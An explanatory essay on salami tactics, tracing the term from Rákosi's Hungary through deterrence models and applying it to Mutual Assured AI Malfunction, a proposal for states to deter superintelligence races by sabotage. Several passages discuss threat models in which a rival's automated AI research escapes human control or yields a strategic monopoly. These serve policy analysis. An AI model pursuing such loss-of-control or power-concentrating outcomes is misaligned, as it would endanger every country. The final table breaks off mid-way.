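# Salami tactics and the red-line problem in AI deterrence

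## Where the term comes from and the ideas it rests on

Salami tactics, or salami slicing, means gaining ground by repeated steps, each too small to provoke the response that the whole gain would. The term now figures in a dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal for states to use threats of sabotage to deter each other from racing to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). Critics reply that a state could reach superintelligence by steps that no rival would think worth attacking.

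The term "salami tactics" comes from Hungarian party politics after the Second World War, where it had less to do with deterrence than it does today.

### How the Hungarian Communists came to power

The best-known account of salami tactics is *How we took over Hungary* (Rákosi, 1952), a speech that Mátyás Rákosi, the leader of Hungary's Communists, gave to a training course for party members on 29 February 1952. He could speak frankly about the party's methods because it had already disposed of its rivals. In 1945 many Communists had wanted to use the arrival of the Red Army to restore the dictatorship of the proletariat that Hungary had briefly had in 1919. The leaders joined a broad coalition instead. They kept the final aim out of public debate because even a theoretical discussion of it "would have caused alarm among our partners in coalition".

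The Hungarian Communists had reason to be careful. In the election of November 1945 they won 17 percent of the vote, roughly level with the Social Democrats, while the Smallholders' Party, which had the support of most of the peasantry, won about 56 percent. The Communists still demanded the posts of deputy prime minister and interior minister, and after some delay got both. The Interior Ministry gave them control of the police.

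The first slice came in March 1946, four months after the election. Early that month the Communists, the Social Democrats, the Peasant Party and the trade unions formed a Left Bloc, which declared that it would keep working with the democratic members of the Smallholders Party but not with its "reactionary" right wing. On 7 March the bloc held mass demonstrations in Budapest. The Smallholders gave way and, by Rákosi's count, expelled 21 of their own deputies.

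Hungarian historians have studied that week closely, and their figures do not quite match Rákosi's or each other's. Lajos Izsák's *A Magyar Szabadság Párt megalakulása és tevékenysége 1946—1947*, a study of the party that the expelled deputies went on to found, names 20 deputies who received expulsion letters on 12 March. Árpád Pünkösti's biography of Rákosi, *Rákosi, Sztálin legjobb tanítványa* (2004), gives 23. The English text of the address gives a crowd of 40,000, which looks like a missing zero, since Izsák puts it at nearly 400,000 and Pünkösti at 300,000.

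The Smallholders, the party under attack, helped choose which of their own politicians to drop and gave a respectable reason for doing so. Talks between the parties began with a list of nearly 40 names. According to Izsák, the Smallholder leaders wanted to protect the center of their party, so they preferred to lose politicians who were also their personal opponents, and some of the most prominent men dropped had not been on the first list. On 11 March the prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, himself a Smallholder, told the party's deputies that the leadership was acting for the sake of internal unity and not because outsiders wished it.

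Rákosi then let the Smallholders know that the Soviets would not receive a Hungarian delegation to prepare for the peace talks until the government had shown that it was serious about fighting for democracy. Pünkösti takes this to have meant giving up more deputies, which the Smallholders did. In the winter of 1946–47 the Communists announced that they had uncovered a conspiracy against the republic, and more Smallholders lost their seats or went to prison. The party's general secretary, Béla Kovács, was also accused. Parliament's immunity committee refused to hand him over, so Soviet authorities arrested him themselves at the end of February 1947. Nagy was on holiday in Switzerland when he too was accused, in his case of leading the conspiracy. He resigned around the start of June and stayed abroad, and the Smallholders' Party began to break up. After new elections in 1947 the Communists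 turned on the Social Democrats, and in June 1948 the two parties merged on what Rákosi called "Leninist–Stalinist principles".

The party made an exception to its gradual approach for the State Security Authority, the secret police. Rákosi said the party had claimed it from the first minute and had refused to share out its posts among the coalition parties. TIME magazine remarked in April 1952 that here Rákosi had insisted on the whole sausage from the start.

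### What Rákosi called by that name

People who cite the address usually take "salami tactics" to mean asking for a little, getting it, and asking for a little more, and Rákosi did describe that method. Early in the address he said that when the party wanted something it first measured the likely reactions, and that "whenever it was possible we started by putting forward modest claims", so that the enemy would not join forces against it. Then it raised the claims. The party first asked only for government control of the banks and later for the nationalization of the largest ones. It nationalized industry in four or five phases over several years, beginning with the mines and moving on to the big machine factories and the foundries. In the land reform, it similarly set the lower limit for confiscation at 200 Hungarian acres, which left most of the richer peasants' farms alone and avoided a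 fight with their owners.

In the English translation, though, the word "salami" does not appear in that passage. It appears later, in Rákosi's account of the purges after March 1946. "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'", he said, referring to cutting "reaction" out of the Smallholders' Party in slices.

TIME's report combined the two passages. In it, Rákosi defines salami tactics as "demanding a little more each day", like cutting thin slices from a sausage, and immediately gives the banks and the mines as his example. A later TIME article, *Hungary Salami Days*, repeated the definition as Rákosi's own, and it is still attributed to him.

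TIME may not be to blame. Barry Popik's *Salami Tactics*, a collection of early uses of the phrase, quotes much the same "little more each day" wording from the *Christian Science Monitor* of 3 April 1952, some days before TIME, so the two probably drew on a common translation. That translation may also have been fuller than the one now in circulation, since TIME quotes Rákosi on splitting the Protestant churches from the Catholic, a passage that does not appear in *How we took over Hungary*. Rákosi could have made the connection to the banks himself. Still, the narrower reading has better support. The London *Times* of 19 May 1952, which Popik also reproduces, reported that Rákosi had used the phrase for "one stage" of the takeover, the slicing of the Smallholders. Andy Anderson's history *Hungary '56* quotes a different English version of the address in the chapter *Salami and Reparations*,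 and there too the phrase refers to the Smallholders.

The two methods work differently. When the Communists cut up the Smallholders' Party, each slice left the party less able to resist the next. When they moved from bank supervision to bank nationalization, they were slicing the prize rather than the opponent, and they relied on each demand being too modest to unite anyone against it. The argument about AI deterrence uses the phrase in this second sense. A state that improves its AI systems step by step does not thereby make its rivals less able to retaliate. If the tactic works, it is because they never find the right moment to do so.

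### Who coined it, and whether there was a plan

It is unclear whether Rákosi invented the phrase, though reference books often credit him with doing so in the late 1940s. In the address, he recalls it as a name already in use. One translation says "we called" it that, and Anderson's says "In those days this was called 'salami tactics'".

People in Budapest were using the salami image by the middle of 1947. The *Oxford English Dictionary*, in the entry that Popik reprints, cites the Latin American edition of TIME for 9 June of that year, within days of Nagy's resignation. The magazine reported that people in the capital considered the Smallholders' Party wrecked and were saying that "Rakosi has eaten the last of the salami". The earliest printed examples of the full phrase "salami tactics" in Popik's collection date from 1952.

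Such a joke sounds more like something the victims would say than the victor, and the historian Norman Stone has suggested that the phrase may have come from Zoltán Pfeiffer, a hardline opponent of Rákosi. Pfeiffer was one of those victims. In 1946 the Soviet deputy head of the Allied Control Commission, the body through which the Allies supervised Hungary, demanded his resignation from a post in the Justice Ministry, and in the autumn of 1947 the authorities dissolved the opposition party he led. The 1947 line fits Stone's suggestion but doesn't prove it, since others in Budapest could have made the same joke. We can say with some confidence that Rákosi made the phrase famous, and he may well have taken it from people who meant it as an accusation.

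Rákosi also had an interest in making the takeover look cleverer than it was. In *Dark Continent*, a history of twentieth-century Europe, Mazower (1998) doubts that the Communist takeovers in eastern Europe were planned in advance. The historian Hugh Seton-Watson had divided them into three stages (genuine coalition, bogus coalition, one-party regime), and Mazower notes that the Soviets also came to describe them in stages. He suggests that both may have seen more order in the events than there was. The Soviet leadership seems to have been hesitant before 1947, and a party with a reliable plan is unlikely to have begun with a humiliating election.

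The Hungarian details mostly support this. Marshal Voroshilov, who headed the Allied Control Commission, tried to forbid the rally of March 1946, but Rákosi went ahead anyway. Voroshilov took up the cause only after the crowds had turned out. He then pressed the Smallholders to expel 70 deputies, and they expelled about a third of that number. Izsák concludes that the expulsions weakened the right wing far less than the Communists had intended. The 1948 merger was even messier. According to Pünkösti's *Rákosi a csúcson* (1996), Stalin advised the Social Democratic leader to keep the parties separate, Rákosi would have preferred to smash the Social Democrats, and the two party leaders were away when their deputies rushed the merger through. Stalin could have stopped it but did not. He had already abandoned gradualism by September 1947, according to Country Studies, an American series of country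 handbooks.

So the March campaign was deliberate, but the three-year sequence probably was not. The Communists took what they could get at each point and saw the pattern only afterwards. This matters for later uses of the idea because small gains can add up to a large one even when nobody planned it.

Hungary is an awkward model for deterrence theory in another respect. The Smallholders had votes but no threat of their own that small steps could avoid triggering, while their opponents had Soviet troops in the country. After one outspoken Smallholder speech in parliament, Pünkösti reports, the Control Commission reminded the government of its reparations and then announced that it was calling in a food loan to the capital. In a passage that TIME quoted, Rákosi said that with Soviet forces present, "no open armed revolt was possible". Small steps made the takeover smoother, but it is hard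 to believe that they alone made it possible. Explaining what they can do against an opponent strong enough to hit back requires a few terms from strategy.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

**Deterrence** means discouraging an action by making its expected cost exceed its expected gain. In the simplest model, someone is considering an act that would bring a gain *G* if it succeeded, with a chance *s* of success. The attempt costs a certain effort *e*. There is also a chance *q* that somebody responds, at a cost *C* to the person who acted. Deterrence holds when

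*e* + *qC* > *sG*.

A driver would save $10 by parking illegally, with no effort and no doubt of finding a space, but risks a $60 fine. If wardens catch one offender in ten, the expected fine is $6 and the driver parks. If they catch one in five, the expected fine is $12 and the driver looks for a garage. Only the driver's estimate of *q*, here the chance of being caught, differs between the two cases. The economist Thomas Schelling saw that small steps work mainly by changing this estimate.

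**Deterrence by denial** is a threat to make the action fail. A good bicycle lock can deter even a thief who runs no risk of arrest, because it lowers *s* so far that the bicycle is no longer worth the effort of stealing. A defender who relies on denial has to convince attackers that the defense will work, but doesn't have to convince them that it would retaliate.

**Deterrence by punishment** leaves the action possible but threatens harm that outweighs the benefit of success. The standard example is mutual assured destruction in the Cold War. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have stopped a full nuclear attack by the other, but each could still have destroyed the attacker's cities afterward. *s* hardly matters in this case, because *C* is so large that even a modest chance of retaliation is enough to deter. The weak point is doubt that anyone would carry out such a threat,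 especially over something minor. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, modeled the name MAIM on mutual assured destruction.

A **red line** is the act or condition that a state says will trigger its response. On 22 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that if anyone fired a nuclear missile from Cuba at any country in the Americas, the United States would respond as if the Soviet Union had attacked it directly, with full retaliation. This red line was unusually clear because a missile launch can't be partial and both sides would know at once if one happened. Most things that states would like to forbid, such as building up an army or meddling in a neighbor's politics, come in degrees.

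A **fait accompli** is a change made without the rival's consent, which the rival must then accept or try to reverse. On the night of 12 to 13 August 1961, East German police and soldiers closed the border around West Berlin with barbed wire. The Western powers had garrisons in the city, but to remove the wire they would have had to use force first, on ground the East controlled. If the East Germans had asked for permission, the West could have refused without using force. Instead, the Western powers protested but left the wire standing, and within days the East Germans began putting up concrete. Each step in salami tactics is usually a small fait accompli too, but salami tactics needs a series of steps, whereas the border closure was one large change made in a single night.

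## How small steps defeat a threat

A threat deters only if the other side expects the threatener to act on it. Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, explained how small steps, or salami tactics, weaken that expectation. His first example is a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in, which doesn't yet count as being "in" the water. If nobody objects, he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He wades about at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out because he keeps coming back. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

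The parents never drop the rule, but they have to keep deciding whether what the child is doing now is different enough from what they allowed a minute ago to be worth making a scene over, and each time it isn't.

When a state makes a commitment, it cannot define in advance everything that would violate it. Sometimes the vagueness is deliberate. In the 1950s President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States might or might not respond to a Chinese Communist attack on Quemoy, a small Nationalist island close to the mainland, depending on whether the attack looked like part of an assault on Formosa (Taiwan). More often the vagueness is unavoidable. Even the most careful contracts have gaps, and people who guard their rights jealously still overlook minor trespasses because going to court costs too much. Similarly, no country starts a war the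 first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. Every commitment therefore has a threshold below which it doesn't operate, and Schelling adds that the threshold itself is usually unclear.

An unclear threshold encourages states to test it. A state stops a convoy or flies a plane over a border, and if it meets resistance, it calls the incident an accident or says an officer acted without orders. The excuse gives the other side a reason not to retaliate and lets the intruder withdraw without seeming to back down. If nobody objects, the intruder repeats the act on a larger scale and can cite the first as a precedent.

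A probe gives the defender an incident to respond to, but often there is no distinct incident. Where a minor offense shades into a major one through what Schelling calls "a continuous gradation of activity", the intruder can start well below the threshold and escalate in steps too small to notice. Small violations of a truce can become larger ones without the defender ever facing something plainly worse than the day before.

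Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes in *National Security Strategy* illustrate salami tactics with an imaginary Cold War campaign. The Soviets send military advisers to East Germany, then tank brigades, saying they will help with the training. They stage incidents on the edge of West Berlin and send in a division, saying it will keep things calm. They close the road to the city, claiming a sovereign right to do so, and the East Germans offer to supply the city instead. Each move has an innocent description, and it is hard to say which one began the invasion.

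Delay hurts the defender because once a step is complete, the defender has to reverse it rather than deter it. To deter, a state sets up its threat and waits for the other side to move first. To reverse a completed step, it needs what Schelling called *compellence*, a threat meant to make the other side act. The defender then has to move first, set a deadline and decide how far back the intruder must go, much as a parent may have to wade in to get a child out of the water.

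Schelling thought the tactic could fail. In his view, the Soviets used it in Cuba for a long time, apparently without realizing that American tolerance had a limit. The Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would fall below the American threshold. An unclear threshold makes such miscalculations likely, since the intruder doesn't know where it is either.

Ideally, a defender would have a trip-wire, something an attacker cannot avoid setting off. Slantchev explains that American troops in Europe served as one. They were too few to win a land war against the Red Army, but the Soviets could not have attacked without using a large force and killing many Americans. Where no reliable trip-wire is available, Schelling thought that "an occasional booby trap placed at random" might partly serve the same purpose. If a state sometimes reacts fiercely to things it could have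 ignored, every small step against it becomes a gamble. But he doubted that a government known for being responsible could keep looking impetuous forever.

### When a rival lets a slice go

Schelling argued from examples and did not specify exactly when a slice will go unpunished. Maass (2021) tried to do this with a small game-theoretic model in an article also called *Salami Tactics*.

He gives salami tactics four defining features. They occur within a lasting *rivalry*, in which each side treats the other's gain as its own loss. Each step is a *fait accompli*, and is *limited* enough that the state taking it does not expect major retaliation. Finally, there is a *prospect of repetition*. A state that tries one slice and gives up when it meets resistance was still using the tactic, and it does not need a plan for later slices when it takes the first.

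In the model, a state takes a slice and its rival either accepts the loss or retaliates. Call the influence that the rival loses *i*, and the further losses it expects if it does nothing *x*. Accepting then costs the rival

*i* + *x*.

Retaliating costs *r*, whether or not it works. With probability *v* it does work: the rival recovers the slice and heads off the later losses. With probability 1 − *v* it fails, and the rival loses *i* + *x* anyway. The expected cost of retaliating is therefore

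*r* + (1 − *v*)(*i* + *x*).

The rival accepts the slice if accepting is the cheaper of the two:

*i* + *x* < *r* + (1 − *v*)(*i* + *x*).

Subtracting (1 − *v*)(*i* + *x*) from both sides leaves

*r* > *v*(*i* + *x*).

In words, the rival lets the slice go when retaliation would cost more than it could expect to save.

The state taking the slice has a calculation of its own. If it expects the rival to accept, it goes ahead when the slice, plus whatever further gains it hopes for, is worth more than the cost of taking it. Together the two calculations give Maass five conditions that favor salami tactics:

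- Retaliation would cost the rival a lot.
- Retaliation probably wouldn't reverse the gain.
- The slice is cheap to take.
- The rival has little fear of further slices.
- The state itself expects further gains.

Salami tactics work best for a state that intends to take much more but whose rival thinks it has nearly finished. States that use them therefore have good reason to sound satisfied with what they already have.

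Maass also combines the two calculations into a single inequality, *r* > *v*(*c* + *x* − *y*), where *c* is the cost of taking the slice and *y* is the further gain that the state expects. This inequality follows from the other two, but it omits the size of the slice and can hold even when the rival's condition fails. If both sides expect the same later slices, *x* and *y* cancel, leaving *r* > *vc*, which would suggest that a state can get away with almost any action for which *c* is low. The rival's condition is therefore safer to use.

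Suppose a prize is worth 40, the rival loses 10 by retaliating, and retaliation has an even chance of working. If the state takes the whole prize at once, the rival can expect retaliation to save 20, which is more than the 10 it loses, so it retaliates. If the state takes a slice worth 2 and the rival expects it to take no more, retaliation would save only 1 on average, so the rival lets the slice go. If the rival reasons this way each time, the state can take the whole prize in twenty slices.

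A rival who foresees all twenty slices will count the 38 it would lose later as well as the 2 it is losing now, and will retaliate at the first slice as it would have against the grab. But if it hesitates, and retaliation can only recover the latest slice and prevent later ones, the incentive to retaliate shrinks with each slice. After ten slices, the rival has 20 left to lose, and would lose as much by retaliating as it would save. After eleven, it would save 9 and lose 10. From then on, even a rival with perfect foresight has no reason to retaliate.

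Real rivals are less certain. Suppose the rival thinks the state will either stop after the current slice or go on to take everything. The table shows how confident the rival must be that the state will take everything before retaliation makes sense.

| Slices already lost | Value still at stake | Confidence needed to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 47% |
| 5 | 30 | 64% |
| 9 | 22 | 90% |
| 11 | 18 | Retaliation never pays |

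Each small step gives the rival better evidence of the state's intentions, but also leaves the rival with less to save. The tactic succeeds if the amount left to save shrinks faster than the rival's uncertainty about those intentions.

### Florida, Crimea and the wider record

The longer of Maass's two case studies covers how the United States took Florida from Spain in pieces between 1810 and 1819. Spain's American empire was in revolt and could not survive another war. President Madison sent an agent to stir up West Florida, rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge, and a month later Madison annexed the surrounding district. In 1812 another of his agents gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots" and seized Amelia Island. Madison disavowed the agent when Britain protested, but told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots give the land back.

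In 1818 General Andrew Jackson captured all but one of Spain's remaining forts in Florida, supposedly exceeding his orders. The Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, believed that Jackson had exceeded them. Secretary of State John Quincy Adams warned Onís that if the talks dragged on, Spain would have no Florida left to give. Spain ceded Florida the next year in exchange for, among other things, a firm border between the United States and Mexico. Six years later Adams, by then president, asked Mexico about moving that border.

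Russia used similar tactics, including deniable agents, when it seized Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in 2008 and Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. President Putin described the soldiers in unmarked uniforms who took over Crimea as local self-defense groups, and admitted only afterward that Russian servicemen had backed them. The United States ruled out a military response both times.

Crimea differs in that Putin probably expected sanctions and went ahead anyway. In the model, a state that is sure of retaliation will still take the slice if (1 − *v*)(*i* + *y*) exceeds the cost of the slice plus the punishment. Sanctions were never likely to get Crimea back, so *v* was close to zero, and only a very large punishment could have deterred him. By the end of 2015, Russia's prime minister estimated that sanctions had cost the country more than $100 billion, although Putin had probably expected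 less damage. In February 2022, Russia gave up salami tactics and invaded Ukraine outright, which drew a much heavier response.

Maass chose both cases because they fit the model closely, so they illustrate it but do not test it. All five conditions were present in each case, so the cases cannot show which ones mattered or whether states hold back when the conditions are missing. They do show that the tactic is older than nuclear weapons.

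Scholars have usually explained crises as contests of resolve, in which states make gains by threatening each other. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), the political scientist Dan Altman instead treated a crisis as a contest between a challenger looking for gains it can simply take and an adversary trying to prevent that. In later work, which Maass cites, Altman found that since the First World War states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by fait accompli as by coercive threat.

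That ratio compares two ways of gaining territory and does not show how many of the seizures belonged to a series, so it is better evidence for the fait accompli than for salami tactics. Altman's recent book *Taking Territory* comes closer to evidence for salami tactics. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), it finds that large conquests have become less common since 1945 while small, targeted seizures have continued. States attempting conquest now more often seize a small region and try to avoid a war, whereas before 1945 they often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories.

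### Whether to fight now or concede again

In the worked example, the rival who foresaw all twenty slices retaliated at the first. That assumes it had to choose between acting then and never acting. If it can also act later, the case for acting immediately is much weaker. The rival loses 30 on average if it retaliates at the first slice, 10 from the retaliation and half of the 40 at stake. It loses 31 if it waits until the second, and each further delay adds only 1. The rival can nearly always find a reason to think a delay is worth that much, since the state might stop by itself or an ally might change its mind. After ten such delays, what remains is no longer worth fighting for.

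In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) showed that a defender may be right to keep conceding even when it knows exactly what further demands will follow. In his model, two states share a territory. In each round, one of them imposes a new division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The odds in that war depend on how much land each side held in the previous round, so a defender that gives up land now will face worse odds if it fights later. Even so, war never breaks out as long as the states can divide the land as finely as they like and small changes in territory bring only small changes in the odds. The expanding state takes just enough each time to leave the defender indifferent between accepting and fighting.

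In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Each slice is then a fraction *w*(1 − *δ*)² of the whole territory. Here *w* is the defender's cost of war, as a multiple of what it would gain from holding the entire territory for one round, and *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next round relative to this one. If *w* is 2 and *δ* is 0.9, each slice is 2 percent of the territory, and a defender that starts with half of it has nothing left after 25 rounds.

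If land brought no military advantage, the expanding state could take 20 percent at once but would then have to stop. When land does bring an advantage, the defender fears growing weaker and tolerates only slices a tenth of that size, but the expanding state can keep taking them.

How far the slicing goes depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning. If a little more land makes a state much more likely to win, the larger state gradually absorbs the smaller one. If it makes less difference, the defender becomes more determined as its holdings shrink, and the two sides settle at a rough balance.

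War can still occur in Fearon's model if the next slice cannot be small. The disputed good may be indivisible, or one more piece, such as a river line or the Golan Heights, might give the expanding state a sudden jump in military strength. If that state would rather fight than go without the piece, the defender may do better to fight before losing it. The expanding state would be willing to promise not to exploit the jump, but nobody could hold it to that promise.

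Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts within a single period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In his simplest case, with states that care enough about the future, a declining state should fight if

*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where *Δ* is the coming rise in its opponent's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the state should fight to prevent a jump of more than 25 percentage points. It should not fight to prevent a jump of two points, even if it knows that many more are on the way.

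Governments rarely know how much a rival wants. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, modeled Britain's position in the 1930s as that of a declining state unsure of a rising state's aims. Concessions are better than war if those aims are limited, but if they are unlimited, it is better to fight early, before the declining state loses more strength. Standing firm early therefore means fighting from a stronger position, but it also raises the risk of an unnecessary war. In the model, the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

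Powell's later article describes a similar pattern in Britain's response to Hitler. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, accepted that this might be the first step in an eastward expansion but thought it wrong to rush to conclusions. A few days before war began in 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler. Some uncertainty remained even then, and Britain had become surer of what it was facing only after Austria and Czechoslovakia had fallen.

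All these results depend on what counts as one step. Fearon notes that a round in his model has to be long enough for the defender to respond and for the expanding state to turn its last gain into military strength. A government that needs a year to notice a change and agree on a response in effect faces a year's worth of slices at once, and should judge them together.

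## Whether gradual AI progress would ever trigger sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, gives two reasons for states to fear a rival's superintelligence. If the rival kept control of it, it could develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps including ways to disable other countries' nuclear forces, and so gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. The rival could also lose control of it, which would endanger every country. In either case, the paper argues, a threatened state would rather sabotage the project than wait for it to succeed.

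*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible attacks on an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers to wider hostilities. Unlike nuclear retaliation, these attacks would be meant to prevent the harm before it happens, so MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial.

### What would set off an attack

What would trigger sabotage is much vaguer than the threat itself. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk". They call the targets "destabilizing AI projects" without defining the phrase. In a table of AI's policy problems, they class defining escalation thresholds as "wicked", meaning open-ended and without clear criteria for success.

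The clearest candidate for a red line is the intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They describe recursion as a path to both strategic monopoly and loss of control, but their chapter on deterrence doesn't name it as a red line. Hendrycks did so soon afterward in a post on X, using the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research.

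An appendix to the paper lists three "critical capabilities": highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues present these as a better guide to policy than the vague term "artificial general intelligence", not as grounds for sabotage. Their proposed virology red line would forbid publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of a model with expert-level virology skills, to keep them from terrorists. Only the third capability overlaps with recursion, and having a system that could do the research is different from running thousands of copies to do it.

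### The salami-slicing objection

David Abecassis made the fullest case against these lines in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. He lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The last four concern the threat and the state it is aimed at. The first three concern the red line:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
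2. The other side can monitor the line.
3. The other side can communicate it clearly.

A full invasion of Taiwan comes close to meeting all three conditions. China could not take the island by force without one, satellites would detect the preparations, and everyone knows what an invasion is. Automated research has no clear starting point. AI systems already help researchers, each generation helps more, and Abecassis expects the speed-up to grow smoothly. It would never be easy for a rival to show that the latest improvement had crossed the line.

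Abecassis sees three difficulties with the obvious remedy of drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make recursion possible. The first is that AI advances broadly, so a company that builds a better programmer also builds a better AI researcher, whether or not it means to. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks skill in cyberattacks, too, increasingly comes as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. A line against one dangerous skill could therefore easily end up ruling out better models of any kind.

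Progress is also hard to predict, even within one field. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat its projections again, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. A model can also keep improving after its main training ends, through further training or better software around it, so an inspector's finding that it is harmless could be out of date within three months.

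Even the developers find these things confusing, and a foreign government would have to judge them from a distance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of attack would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs to see the line before it can credibly threaten to enforce it, and it would see the line only if the threat had already secured inspections.

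Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A state can tolerate an enemy's nuclear weapons for decades and still know that it must respond to a launch, but AI development has no equivalent of a launch. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how the United States might exploit this by expanding its computing capacity and the size of its training runs so slowly that no single increase would prompt China to intervene.

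Jason Ross Arnold raises a different worry in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that states may misjudge a rival's progress. They can count its chips and data centers, but progress also depends on algorithms and on learning more from less data, which are much harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far fewer resources than its American competitors. Arnold adds that breakthroughs may come in sudden spurts, that many laboratories at many sites would need watching, and that the necessary spying would look much like stealing secrets to win the race. A state could miss a real bid for superintelligence, or attack a cloud computing project because it mistook the project's stockpile of chips for such a bid.

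The problem Arnold describes goes beyond salami slicing because rivals may not know how far AI development has advanced. In Schelling's example, the parents could see exactly how deep the child was standing and still found no good moment to object.

### Gradual before the line, fast after it

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that recursion is a usable red line. They think a rival would clearly be justified in disrupting a huge fleet of AIs that was designing its own successors without human help. They also think the rival would have time to act, because, they write, most projections put the gap between the start of a recursion and superintelligence at months to years. They add that an attacker does not need a precise line to deter.

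Abecassis had already questioned the timing. Some people find it plausible that a recursion would run too fast to identify and respond to, so waiting for one means reacting as late as possible. This is compatible with his other objection, that progress is too smooth to react to, because progress can be smooth before the line and fast after it.

Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of all research work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then runs

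1 / (1 − *f*)

times as fast as before. Automating the first 5 percent of the work speeds research up by about 5 percent, which nobody would go to war over. Going from 90 to 95 percent doubles its speed, from ten times the old pace to twenty. At 99 percent it reaches a hundred times. Automation could advance in equal steps throughout, and most of the acceleration would still come at the end.

Real research would speed up less, because testing ideas takes computing power as well as labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that the two matter about equally, so researchers would have to work four times as fast to make discoveries twice as fast. The shortage of computing power could also stop an explosion after the line. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates how soon AI will do all the research from whether progress will then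 keep accelerating. After seeing the evidence of late 2026, Davidson considered early full automation much more likely, but an explosion afterward only moderately more likely.

If progress took off after the line, a rival would have a strong motive to attack beforehand. Fearon's defender keeps conceding only while each concession is small, and Powell's declining state should fight when it faces a large enough jump in its opponent's power, which a recursion could be. But a step in these models lasts as long as the defender takes to respond. A rival could watch a two-year recursion begin and still stop it, whereas a two-week recursion would be a single step, over before most governments had agreed on what was happening. The rival would then have to attack earlier, while progress still looked ordinary, and Abecassis's first objection would fully apply. The reply from Hendrycks and Khoja therefore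 depends heavily on their estimate that a recursion would take months to years, which can't yet be checked because nobody has observed one.

A state could also evade a ban on "fully" autonomous research by keeping a few people to approve the machines' plans. In the simple calculation above, a project that left people 1 percent of the work would run a hundred times as fast as before, but the state could still call it AI-assisted. Delaney calls the line "fuzzy and continuous" for much the same reason.

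### Slicing that nobody planned

Delaney's government uses salami tactics deliberately, but most AI progress does not come about that way. Companies release models to win customers and beat competitors, and they probably give little thought to what a foreign power would tolerate, so it seems odd to call this a tactic.

In Maass's definition, a state needs no plan for later slices, but it does take steps small enough that it expects no major retaliation. A company that never thinks about retaliation meets that condition only by accident. The rival's response depends on what it stands to lose, not on the company's motives, so unplanned progress can avoid retaliation just as deliberate tactics can. But unplanned progress is less reliable, because nobody is keeping the steps below the rival's threshold, and a company could accidentally cross it with one unexpectedly good model.

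AI companies are also bad at salami tactics because the method works best for a state that seems satisfied with what it has, and the leading companies say openly that they want far more. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and they say that most frontier companies plan for a recursion. Given such statements, a rival government has no good reason to think that each new model will be the last.

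A rival state may still doubt that it is losing anything. Spain lost territory when the United States took a piece of Florida, but Chinese models get no worse when an American company improves its own. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind and suggest that if progress stays gradual, no country may ever gain a large lead. A commenter defending MAIM replied under their article that a small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability when progress accelerates. AISI has made two estimates of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that AI can handle doubles. If it doubles every eight months, a six-month lead means handling tasks about 1.7 times as long, and if it doubles every 4.7 months, about 2.4 times as long. A country that stays six months behind can therefore fall further behind in capability if the doubling time shortens.

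### When the sabotage is too weak

Better red lines would not help a state whose sabotage doesn't work. The earlier example from Maass's model had a prize of 40, a slice of 2, a retaliation cost of 10 and an even chance of success. Suppose instead that sabotage usually just delays an AI project, so *v*, the chance that sabotage works, is only 0.2. The table shows what retaliation would save on average, for comparison with its cost of 10.

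| Chance that sabotage works | Rival counts only this slice | Rival counts the whole prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Saves 1, lets it go | Saves 20, retaliates |
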